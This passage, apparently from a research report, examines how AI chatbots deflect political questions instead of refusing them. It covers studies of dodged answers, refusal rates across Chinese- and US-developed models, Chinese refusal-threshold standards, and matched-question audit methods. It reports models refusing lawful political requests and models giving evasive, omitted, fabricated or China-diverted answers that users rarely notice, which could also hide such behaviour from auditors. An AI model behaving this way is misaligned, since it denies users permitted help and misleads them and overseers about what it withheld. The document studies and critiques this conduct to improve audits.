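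The Instagram users went to some trouble to get access because they knew what they had lost. The Beijing students ignored free access because they had little idea what blocked news would offer them until someone gave them a reason to look. A crisis can also give people a reason. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the pandemic led people to get around the Firewall and on to political material that had nothing to do with the virus.

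Roberts (2020) concludes in *Resilience to Online Censorship* that people resist censorship when they are aware of it, have an incentive to look for the information and have the means to get it. When a chatbot deflects a question, the user may have a strong incentive to find the answer and easy access to another source, but neither helps if the user believes the chatbot has answered.

### When listeners miss a dodged question

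Whether people notice a change of subject is a question more about conversation than about censorship. In *The Artful Dodger*, the behavioural scientists Rogers and Norton (2011) tested it with a mock political debate. They filmed a speaker giving an answer about universal health care, then edited the recording so that the moderator asked about either health care or illegal drug use. Viewers then chose, from four options, the question they thought the moderator had asked.

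In the first experiment, with 333 people, 88% of viewers with no special instructions picked the right question when the speaker had answered it, but only 39% did when he had dodged the question about drugs. Many of the others said that the moderator had asked about health care, so the answer had in effect replaced the question in their memory. In a separate group who read the answer on paper, 94% could tell that it fitted a question about health care, so the answer itself was not ambiguous.

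Viewers' goals strongly affected whether they remembered the question. Among those whom Rogers and Norton told to think about whether they liked the speakers, 25% remembered the question about drugs, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Among those told to check whether the speakers answered the question, 69% remembered it. Rogers and Norton infer that people listening to a stranger normally focus on judging the person and assume that the answer is relevant. Voters in the 2008 presidential election were no better at spotting the dodge than nonvoters.

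A clumsier dodge failed in a second experiment, with 243 people. When the moderator asked about the War on Terror and the speaker talked about health care, 70% of listeners remembered the question, compared with 54% when the moderator asked about drugs. Listeners also rated the speaker lower for the clumsy dodge, giving him 2.75 out of 6 for qualities such as honesty and likeability. He scored 3.28 for the subtler dodge of the drugs question and 3.46 for a real answer, and the difference between those two scores was not statistically significant.

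In the third experiment, with 275 people, a speaker who smoothly dodged the question scored 3.24, while one who answered it honestly but with many pauses and "um"s scored 2.78. This is a problem for anyone who relies on users' impressions of chatbots, because language models rarely hesitate, whether or not they are answering the question.

In the last experiment, with 288 people, Rogers and Norton kept the question on the screen while the speaker talked. The share who remembered the question about drugs rose from 39% to 88%, close to the 95% when the speaker answered it. The wording of the on-screen text probably matters too. Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" might help a speaker dodge the question, since an evasive answer can easily fit such a caption.

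These experiments measured whether people remembered the question, rather than whether they noticed a dodge. Someone who has forgotten the question can hardly notice that the speaker ignored it, but someone who remembers it may still not have compared it with the answer. Participants also had a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, so the percentages probably overstate how many people noticed.

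Chatbot users wrote the question themselves, usually want the answer, and can normally still see the question above the reply, which should help them notice a dodge more easily than the debate audience did. But Rogers and Norton left open whether people who ask a question notice a dodge more often than people who watch. A long reply can push the question out of sight, and a voice assistant never displays it. The percentages from the debate therefore don't apply directly to chatbots, but subtle dodges are probably still harder to notice than clumsy ones. In the invented example of Port Verrin, a user who asked about the protests would probably notice an answer about the regatta, but would more easily miss the dodge in an answer about how residents can object to a planning application.

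### What users think of different refusals

Researchers have asked chatbot users what they think of refusals, which is different from asking what they noticed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of the forms that refusals take, reports that users in an early experiment by Wester and colleagues (2024) found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than denials that gave information or redirected them.

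*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of 480 people in the United States. Each participant saw eight questions, such as how vaccines work or how to light a fire without matches, with an innocent or malicious reason for asking. Half of the replies were full answers, and the other half used one of four styles of withholding. Participants rated every reply on seven-point scales.

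In this study, "redirection" means that the chatbot openly declines and then suggests something else, so it counts as a refusal here, not a deflection. Of the four styles, partial compliance is the closest to deflection and omission. Zheng and colleagues designed these replies to look cooperative while staying vague or incomplete, with no sign that the chatbot was holding anything back.

| Style of reply | How far the chatbot seemed to comply, compared with a full answer | Frustration (1 to 7) | Transparency (1 to 7) |
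|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 4.18 points lower | 5.15 | 2.72 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 3.39 points lower | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with redirection | 3.13 points lower | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Undisclosed partial answer | 1.34 points lower | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Full answer | – | 2.30 | 5.35 |

Participants rated how transparent the chatbot seemed "in its decision-making about what to disclose". They scored replies that hid what they left out slightly higher than refusals that came with an explanation, and much higher than direct refusals.

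Participants rated the partial answers as less compliant than full ones, so they noticed at least some difference. But they may have found those answers thin without suspecting that the chatbot was withholding anything. Every participant also saw four full answers in the same session, which gave them an advantage over ordinary users. A test of noticing would have to ask people whether the chatbot had left anything out, and what, and then compare their replies with the full answer. Zheng and colleagues did not do this, because they wanted to know which refusals people would tolerate.

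Based on user ratings, researchers recommend partial compliance as the best way to handle risky requests. It may well be the kindest way to withhold instructions for something dangerous. But a chatbot that gave vague answers about a protest would also get better ratings, and a developer who looked only at satisfaction scores would see an improvement.

### What complaints and raters will miss

User complaints will over-represent refusals. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 questions, every user notices, and one in 20 of them complains. The developer receives 50 complaints. If the developer then retrains the model to deflect, and only 39% of users notice, as in the debate experiment, the same complaint rate produces about 20 complaints. That is a 60% drop, even though users have learned nothing more. The complaint rate is invented and the 39% comes from a different setting, but complaints should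 fall whenever users notice deflections less often than refusals. The lower frustration that Zheng and colleagues measured would probably reduce complaints further.

The complaints that do arrive will come disproportionately from people who already know the subject, such as someone who was at the Port Verrin march. An auditor can therefore treat a complaint about deflection as a useful lead, but should not take a lack of complaints as evidence that the AI isn't deflecting.

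Human raters face the same difficulty as the debate audience if they read answers one after another and judge how good each one sounds. They need to see the user's full question, not just a topic label, the whole time they are reading the answer. They also need to be told to check whether the answer addresses the question, since that instruction alone raised recall from 39% to 69% in the first debate experiment. A rater who can see the question should catch the answer about planning applications, but will still miss an omission without an independent account of what happened.

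## How often do language models deflect instead of refusing?

Language models deflect often enough to change the result of an audit, but the rate varies with the model, the language and the definition. When Liu and colleagues put political requests to four Chinese-developed models, they counted deflections in 2.2% of the English answers and 23.0% of the Chinese ones. An audit of 269 models, including many from the United States and Europe, classed 7.4% of answers as evasive.

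### Requests that differ in one respect

Liu and colleagues tested ten models. Four came from US companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are small models that anyone can download and run.

Pan and Xu found that Chinese-developed models refuse more political questions than other models do, but those models might simply be more cautious about everything. Liu and colleagues first tested this by comparing groups of models. The gap between Chinese-developed and US models was about 18 percentage points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But this extra gap disappeared when the researchers left out the two most permissive US models, so it is weak evidence about Chinese-developed models in general.

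Their stronger evidence comes from comparing each model with itself. They wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics, such as pension reform, voter identification and rules for campus speech. In every request, an ordinary citizen asks for help with something lawful and peaceful. The researchers varied three features:

- the place, which was a pair of cities in China, a pair in a foreign democracy or a pair of invented towns;
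- the collective-action potential, which was high if the citizen wanted to organise others (for a protest, petition, boycott or strike, for example) and low if the citizen wanted to write something alone;
- the political direction, which was for or against the government's policy.

One request, for example, is for help organising simultaneous protests in Xi'an and Suzhou against the Chinese government's press-registration policy. The matched versions change only the names of the cities and the government, moving the protests to Tokyo and Osaka or to the invented towns of Oakridge and Pineville. The invented towns show whether a model reacts to China in particular or to any named place. The researchers added 12 apolitical requests, such as organising a charity book drive, to see whether models avoid helping with any kind of organising.

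### What the models refused in English

| Share of English requests refused | China | Foreign democracy | Invented towns | Organising others | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| US-developed models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small downloadable models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of requests about China and 24.0% of the same requests about a foreign democracy. They treated invented towns much like foreign ones, so the higher refusal rate was due to the mention of China. Most of the refusals about foreign democracies came from Doubao, which refused 61.1% of those requests, while the other three models each refused between 11% and 13%.

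Models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to write alone, even when the citizen supported the government. They refused 23.6% of pro-government requests for writing and 53.7% of those for organising. King and colleagues found a similar pattern among human censors, who deleted posts about protests whether or not the posts favoured the government.

The resemblance is weaker than the averages suggest. Doubao refused organising requests 49 percentage points more often than writing requests, but DeepSeek refused both at almost the same rate. The Chinese-developed models also refused somewhat more often when the citizen wanted to organise an apolitical event. Organising raised refusals by about 19 points more for political activities than for apolitical ones, but with only four models, the researchers' more cautious statistical test could not rule out chance.

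Chinese-developed models also refused 42% of requests to write criticism of a government policy, even though these requests did not involve organising people. King and colleagues found that censors mostly left such criticism alone. To test whether the models refused because they could not tell criticism from organising, Liu and colleagues gave the four models the same requests in Chinese and asked them to classify each one instead of carrying it out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the requests that did not involve organising and 99.8% of those that did. Doubao declined to classify 62 of 432 times, and 61 of these cases concerned organising in China.

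The test was easy because the organising requests ask for help to "organize" an event, while the others ask for help to write something. But the requests that the models refused were worded just as clearly. In English, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi refused about a fifth of the requests that they had labelled in Chinese as not organising anyone. The share ranged from 8% for Kimi to 35% for DeepSeek. These refusals therefore don't come from failing to tell the two kinds of request apart, but the test cannot show whether they come from training or a filter.

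In a separate part of the study, rewording the request overcame many refusals, so a high refusal rate does not mean that determined users get no help.

### A similar pattern in US models

The US-developed models also refused 22.9% of requests about China and almost none about anywhere else. Whether a request supported or opposed a government affected their refusal rate only when the request involved organising. They refused about 8% of requests to organise in support of a government and about 22% of requests to organise against one.

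The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a comparable difference across more countries. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in English, eight from US companies and two from DeepSeek. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions. The models refused 14% of requests about targets in countries that tolerate such criticism, like Chile and Japan, and 34% of requests about targets in countries that punish it, like Thailand and Saudi Arabia.

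The Board's figures include some deflections, because its reviewers counted a limerick with no criticism in it as a refusal. The figures are therefore closer to a measure of how often models did not help, and they do not separate deflections from open refusals.

US companies do not need Chinese approval to serve American users, so concern for the user's safety may explain some of these refusals better than censorship does. When models in the Board's study advised against joining protests in restrictive countries, they often mentioned legal or physical danger. But the Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably show why it answered as it did. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III.

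### What changed in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese-developed models. Requests to organise people again drew more refusals, by 29.9 percentage points in Chinese and 27.1 in English. But in Chinese, the models refused requests about China only 18.4 points more often than the same requests about a foreign democracy, compared with 62.2 points in English.

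When only refusals are counted, the gap between how the models treat China and other countries is much smaller in Chinese than in English, partly because this count misses deflections. When Liu and colleagues also counted deflections as no help, the gap in Chinese widened to 32.3 points, because the models deflected more often when the request concerned China. The English gap stayed the same because deflections in English were rare.

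However, deflection accounts for only about a third of the difference between the two languages. Counting it adds 13.9 points to the Chinese gap, which was 43.8 points smaller than the English gap before deflection was counted. When asked in Chinese, the models may also have helped more with requests about China or refused more requests about other countries.

### What the 23.0% includes

In their main text, Liu and colleagues describe deflections as answers that point to official channels, heavily qualify their help or otherwise avoid the task. Under the codebook in their appendix, however, an answer counts as a refusal if it only points to official channels or answers a different, safer question. The 23.0% therefore consists of answers that gave some of the requested help but hedged it.

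Kimi helped with the petition request when the city was Canadian but only pointed to official channels when the cities were Chinese. This is plainly a deflection, but it counts as a refusal under the codebook.

The true rate of deflection could be higher than 23.0%, because some deflections were counted as refusals, including among the refusals that make up the 86.1% in English. It could also be lower, because some of the hedged answers may have been useful despite their caveats. Adding refusals and deflections together corrects for the first problem but still counts useful answers with caveats as no help.

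The labels for the Chinese answers are also more provisional than those for the English ones. Two AI reviewers labelled every answer as full help, partial help or refusal. For the English answers, the researchers resolved disagreements with a further machine-assisted check, and human coders who read a sample of 480 answers closely agreed with the AI labels on which were refusals. The Chinese answers had not yet been through the machine-assisted check.

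This is a particular problem for deflection, because the reviewers rarely agreed on which answers gave partial help. In the English data from all ten models, 408 answers received that label from at least one reviewer, but only five received it from both. One reviewer used it for 11% of answers and the other for less than 1%. The comparison between 2.2% and 23.0% is between adjudicated English labels and provisional Chinese ones. The large difference may well be real, but the exact figure for Chinese could change considerably.

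### Answers about China to questions about other countries

An independent test supports the finding that Chinese-developed models deflect more in Chinese. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank in Bratislava, asked four such models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries other than China. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, protests and human rights. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far it shifted from the country in the question to China.

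Many of the high-scoring answers clearly deflect. When the researcher asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia, then turned to China's commitment to peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China" and China's willingness to work with Australia.

In English, 551 of the 5,760 answers (9.6%) scored 2 or 3, meaning that discussion of China had replaced much or nearly all of the answer. About two-thirds of these barely addressed the country in the question. The rate was higher for the ten most sensitive topics, and higher still when the researcher asked about them in Mandarin.

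| Model | Answers diverted to China, English | Answers diverted to China, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

An English-only audit would detect almost no deflection by GLM-5. But Qwen's rate hardly changed with the language, so writing in Chinese does not make every Chinese-developed model deflect more.

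The researcher analysed Taiwan separately because the models reacted to it so strongly. Of 160 answers, 81% diverted to China's official position. Even when asked about Taiwanese food, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

These rates are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who asked for help with political activities and defined deflection differently. CEIAS counted only diversions to China, so an answer that avoided a question about Australian protests by describing Australian wildlife would have scored 0. The test also relied on a single AI judge and one attempt per question. The researcher reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. A user of Kimi's own app might see different answers.

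### Evasive answers from models made elsewhere

SpeechMap, an open research project that asks models to write contentious speech, reports evasive answers as a separate category. Its 2026 update covers 569,000 answers from 269 models, including models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. An AI judge classed 63.6% of the answers as complete, 28.3% as denials and 7.4% as evasive. Evasive answers made up about a fifth of the answers that withheld something, and an audit that counted only denials would have missed them. The 7.4% rate combines models of many ages and origins, so it does not show how often a current US model evades.

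The evasive category is much less stable than its overall share. When SpeechMap replaced its judge, GPT-4o, with Grok-4.1-fast, about 35% of the answers that GPT-4o had called evasive received a different label, compared with about 3% of those it had called complete and 3% of those it had called denials. The share of evasive answers rose by only 0.15 percentage points because thousands of reclassified answers cancelled one another out.

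The disagreement can noticeably change a single model's score even when it hardly affects the average. The new judge lowered the share of requests that Claude Haiku 4.5 was counted as completing from 27.1% to 20.8%, although the model's answers were the same. Someone comparing two versions of a model could easily mistake a difference of that size for a change in the model's behaviour.

Models can also deflect by writing the opposite of what the user asked for. The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, reports an experiment in which its partners at Princeton University asked models for social media posts opposing a viewpoint. Some models wrote posts supporting the viewpoint 22% of the time, without refusing. A user who read the post before publishing it would probably notice. The result could also reflect a misunderstanding of the request, so it is weaker evidence of steering than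 answers that consistently avoid one subject.

Evasion is rare in some ordinary political work. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of political writing tasks connected with Sweden's 2026 election, found that models refused or avoided the task in only 0.9% of 146,350 outputs. That figure combines refusals and avoidance, so the rate for deflection alone must be lower, unless the AI classifier missed some evasive answers. The researchers had not yet finished checking the classifier's labels against human ones.

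A low deflection rate on one set of topics is weak evidence of a low rate on another. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems, five of them made outside China, in 7,500 conversations. The study treats engagement with a question and the opinion given as separate outcomes. All six systems accommodated the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so an inability to take sides does not explain why they held back when they did on political subjects. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that models correctly classified requests that they would not carry out.

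### Why a developer might favour deflection

Deflecting can help a developer avoid several drawbacks of refusing. Zheng and colleagues showed that users find undisclosed partial answers less frustrating than refusals. Auditors who search for refusal phrases also miss these answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that deflection "plausibly" has fewer drawbacks for a developer than an outright refusal. Deflection need not be deliberate, since training on raters' preferences can also produce it.

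Chinese developers may have another reason to deflect instead of refusing, because official guidance sets both minimum and maximum refusal rates. These thresholds first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity. The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, keeps the same figures. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year.

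Under both documents, a provider must build one bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should not. An assessor then draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second.

The permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, national image and history, as well as the "heroic martyrs" whom Zhanggong's commentators praised at Qingming. A separate test requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks, including harm to the national image.

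If a permitted question concerns a painful period in Chinese history, a refusal counts toward the 5% allowance, and a frank answer might fail the separate content test. A bland answer that moves to a safer subject could pass the content test without counting as a refusal.

Neither document defines refusal, so an assessor could count the same kind of deflection as a refusal when the question is forbidden and as an answer when it is permitted. Both documents direct providers to make answers respond better to what the user intends, which a deflection fails to do, but neither sets a minimum score for this. Under the assessment method in the 2025 standard, assessors only check that the provider has technical measures to improve accuracy and reliability.

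One clause in the 2024 document comes closer to calling for deflection. It instructs providers to check what users enter in every conversation, "so as to guide the model to generate positive" content. A developer could reasonably read this as a preference for steering the conversation over ending it. The corresponding chapter of the 2025 standard omits the clause.

These rules give developers a motive, but nobody appears to have shown that the thresholds cause deflection. Liu and colleagues say their experiment cannot identify why the models behave as they do. CEIAS considers Chinese regulation the likely source of the diversions it found, but did not compare models that faced different rules.

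Some of the evidence also fits the explanation poorly. The 2025 standard requires the question banks to cover every language a service supports, so the thresholds alone would not explain ten times as much deflection in Chinese as in English. Developers may have put more effort into Chinese because most of their users write in it. But Chinese-language training text also contains more official phrasing, which a model could reproduce without being trained to pass a test. The stock phrases that CEIAS found across models, such as "win-win cooperation", are consistent with either explanation.

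Better evidence could come from comparing a model before and after its developer prepared it for registration, which a service must complete before public launch. If the thresholds encourage deflection, the later version should refuse fewer permitted questions and deflect more often. According to CEIAS, 611 services had registered by November 2025, but the questions they used to measure unnecessary refusals are not public.

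## Can matched questions and comparison models expose a deflecting answer?

When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspected the cause was nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. One refusal cannot confirm this, because DeepSeek might be unhelpful about travel in general or might have failed only that time. An auditor could investigate by asking for the same advice about a section of the wall without such inscriptions. If DeepSeek answered that question readily but kept refusing the first, a general reluctance to give travel advice could not be the reason.

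King and colleagues applied this logic to human censors by submitting posts about protests and posts about policy from the same accounts. Models are easier to test this way, because an auditor can put both versions of a question to the same model as often as necessary. The method is especially useful for finding deflections, because the control answer shows what the model can do. For example, Kimi's practical advice about a Canadian petition showed that it could have helped with the Chinese one.

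### The refusal gap and the no-help gap

The auditor writes pairs of matched questions, each with a sensitive version and a control version. The refusal gap is the percentage of sensitive questions that the model refuses minus the percentage of control questions that it refuses. The no-help gap is the same subtraction for refusals and deflections together. Suppose an auditor asks 100 pairs of questions and gets these results:

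| | Sensitive questions | Control questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10 | 5 | 5 points |
| Deflections | 30 | 5 | 25 points |
| No help (refusals and deflections) | 40 | 10 | 30 points |

An audit that counted only refusals would find a gap of 5 points instead of the full 30-point no-help gap. If the developer then retrained the model to deflect the ten sensitive questions it used to refuse, the refusal gap would become minus 5, as if the model were now more helpful on sensitive questions, but the no-help gap would still be 30.

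### Telling a gap from chance

A gap can arise by chance. The usual check for paired yes-or-no results, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the model helped with one question and not the other. If the sensitive feature made no difference, the model would be as likely to have helped with the sensitive question as with the other one in each of these pairs.

Suppose that the model helped with neither question in 8 of the 100 pairs. That leaves 32 pairs in which it failed only on the sensitive question and 2 in which it failed only on the control. In 34 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 14 million attempts. If we count only refusals, and the model refused both questions in 3 pairs, the pairs that differ split 7 to 2. Nine tosses would split at least that unevenly 18% of the time, so an auditor who looked only at refusals would have no good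 reason to think that the model treated the two kinds of question differently.

Each question also needs many attempts, because a model's output is partly random and it may deflect a question that it answered fully a minute earlier. If a model deflects a question 30% of the time, a single attempt will miss the deflection 70% of the time, but ten attempts will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

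Asking a model about one protest a hundred times reveals little about how it answers other questions, so repetition cannot make up for a narrow choice of questions. The auditor should therefore calculate a rate for each question first, then compare the rates within each pair, using a test for paired measurements instead of the coin-toss count. Pan and Xu took a similar precaution in their significance tests, treating each model as having answered 145 questions, although most had given 14,500 answers.

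Matched questions always differ slightly in wording, and that difference can also change an answer. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect. The researchers gave seven models hypothetical violations of international law in which two countries swapped the roles of aggressor and target. A judge model scored from 0 to 15 how unevenly each model treated the two versions. When the researchers reworded only the opening sentence and kept the countries in the same roles, the answers still differed substantially. Swapping the countries raised the score by a further 1.24 points.

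Abboud and colleagues also used fictional countries and countries with no recent conflict as controls. Every model's answers were more uneven for countries in tension or at war than for these controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. Without such baselines, an auditor could mistake ordinary inconsistency for political treatment.

### The same questions to nine models

Matched questions work well for requests such as drafting a petition, where only the place name needs to change. They are harder to write for factual topics, because no other event differs from the Tiananmen massacre only in location. Pan and Xu instead put identical questions to different models. Their 145 questions all ask the model to "tell me about" a person, event, organisation or law. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had suppressed on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages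 that the government had blocked individually.

They put the questions to four Chinese-developed and five US-developed models, some in 2023 and some in 2025. They normally asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in random order. When they asked in Chinese, the results were as follows:

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% | about 22% |
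| Ernie Bot | 32% | about 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | about 8% |
| US-developed models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

Pan and Xu's refusal rule combines keywords such as "sorry" with a 100-character limit. It correctly excludes long answers that apologise and then help, but it also misses long deflections. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese-developed model replied that no official information in China described him that way, said that everyone should obey the law, and invited the user to ask about something else. The rule misses this answer on both criteria, because the Chinese text is 108 characters long and contains none of the keywords.

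Only the accuracy measure could catch an answer like that. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key components of the correct one. An answer about the reporter Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. The inaccurate answers followed three patterns:

- refutation, which disputes the question itself, as in the reply about Wei Jingsheng;
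- avoidance, which leaves out the key information, as in the answer about internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall;
- fabrication, which replaces the facts with invented ones, as in the answer that made Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist.

The inaccuracy rate includes ordinary errors as well as deflections. The GPT models got 6% to 10% of answers completely wrong, so some of DeepSeek's 22% is probably ordinary error. BaiChuan may look accurate partly because it had already refused most of the questions. The measure also misses some deflections, such as an answer that mentions Gao Yu's profession and arrest in one sentence and then discusses the rule of law for three paragraphs.

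Answer length is another clue. Pan and Xu compared the average length of answers that weren't refusals. DeepSeek averaged about 600 characters on 30 less sensitive questions but 425 across all 145, while GPT-3.5's average fell only from 550 to 513. Shorter answers are consistent with models leaving things out. But a deflection can be as long as a full answer, so length is more useful for choosing which answers to read than for counting deflections.

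### What the controls can rule out

Chinese-developed models might refuse more because they are less capable or because their developers are more cautious about everything. Pan and Xu tested this with the 30 less sensitive questions, which cover subjects that people in China can discuss publicly or on which the official position is well known, such as Xi Jinping, the Charity Law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They chose the questions by their own judgment, then confirmed that information about the subjects was available on Baidu, the censored Chinese search engine.

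The Chinese-developed models refused the 30 control questions much less often than the full set, and their gap with the US models was smaller on the controls. General incapacity or caution would have affected both sets of questions. The published comparison probably understates the contrast, because the full set includes the controls.

However, the controls are not matched questions. Xi Jinping differs from an imprisoned activist in fame and in how much has been published about him, as well as in sensitivity. A few of the questions are nearly matched. One, which Pan and Xu class as less sensitive, asks about Hong Kong's National Security Law, and another asks how the government has used that law to arrest people. A model that explained the law but was vague about the arrests would provide better evidence of deflection than one that gave more detail about Xi than about an obscure village protest.

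Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. If gaps in Chinese-language training text explained the refusals, switching to English should have removed most of them. All the models refused somewhat more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese-developed and US-developed models.

Some of the translations change more than the language, which weakens this comparison. The Chinese question about 1989 refers to the "June Fourth incident", while the English one refers to the "protests and massacre". The Chinese question about government commentators uses the neutral term "online commentators", while the English one uses "50 Cent Party". The blunter wording could have raised the refusal rate in English and made the language seem less important. The comparison also includes only refusals, so it leaves out the extra deflection that Liu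 and colleagues found in Chinese.

Pan and Xu say that their study is observational and does not show that regulation made the models refuse. The version of ChatGLM they tested predates the August 2023 rules and refused far less often than the later Chinese models, which fits the regulatory explanation. But ChatGLM also originated in academia, which may have shaped how its developers handled politics.

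They also queried the models through programming interfaces, which can miss what happens in the public app. When they tried the apps by hand, Ernie Bot answered some questions by suggesting that the user change the topic and start again, then erased the conversation.

### Taking the politics out of the prompt

Another way to make a control is to remove the political content from a sensitive prompt. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* to separate refusals that prevent harm from refusals that suppress political content. They started with 3,600 sensitive prompts, half from tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld in five countries and half from prompts about China that the researchers had adapted to six countries. GPT-4o extracted each prompt's topics, which the researchers inserted into the question "Can you answer questions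 about [topics]?" They considered this question harmless, so they classed any refusal to answer it as censorship.

Their published rates count only complete refusals. They also recorded partial refusals, in which a model objected but gave some help. Adding these changes the picture:

| Model | Refused completely: original | Refused completely: reworded | Refused completely or partly: original | Refused completely or partly: reworded |
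|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 27% | 66% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 39% | 5% | 58% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 7% | 48% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 1% | 42% | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 26% | 12% | 48% | 18% |
| OLMo 7B | 21% | 2% | 31% | 6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 7% | 41% | 31% |

Yadav and colleagues identify DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 as models that censor because rewording the questions eliminated the smallest share of their refusals. When partial refusals count too, DeepSeek's refusal rate falls by about three-fifths, similar to the drops for Qwen and GPT-4o, while Mixtral's falls by only a quarter. Which model looks worst therefore depends on whether the auditor counts partial refusals, though these are not necessarily deflections, since they may contain what the user wanted.

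The result for Llama 3.1 is even less reliable. GPT-4o, which also sorted the answers, labelled 87% of Llama's replies to the reworded prompts as failures because they were irrelevant, nonsensical or just repeated the instruction. The researchers left failures out of the calculation, so the 27% counted as complete refusals are 27% of the remaining 13%, or about 3% of all replies. The odd prompts may well have confused a small model, but an irrelevant reply can also be a deflection, and this method removes such replies from the audit.

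The larger problem is that the rewording changes the task as well as the politics. It replaces a specific request with a question about whether the model can discuss a subject. A model that replied "Certainly, what would you like to know?" would count as compliant, even if it deflected every question that followed. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the fall in refusals was due to removing the politics.

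In a second test, the researchers kept the wording of each prompt and mathematically erased political information from the model's internal representation of it. Llama 3.1's refusal rate fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo's from 21% to 9%. This method avoids changing the task, but the erasure may also have damaged the models, since LlamaGuard 3, a safety filter, stopped working entirely after the same procedure.

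### Developers' own paired tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of whether their models treat political viewpoints equally. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers for five kinds of bias.

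Two of these kinds are relevant to withholding. In a "political refusal", the model declines to engage without a valid reason. "Asymmetric coverage" means emphasising one perspective or leaving others out when several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for just one. It closely resembles omission, and OpenAI found that it was one of the three most common forms of bias in its models, whereas political refusals were rare.

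OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any sign of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher.

The five versions of a question are not closely matched. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version asks why the military isn't securing it. A commentary published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, objects that adding a slant changes the question, so the answers should not be expected to match. It also argues that giving both sides is not a virtue when one of them is Holocaust denial. OpenAI's definition allows for this by requiring the viewpoints to be legitimate, but someone has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

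Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses more closely matched pairs. Its 1,350 pairs of requests cover 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story, for opposite sides of an issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for even-handedness, refusals, and acknowledgement of opposing views. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

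Anthropic has since repeated the test on newer models. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused less often (2.1% compared with 5.1%).

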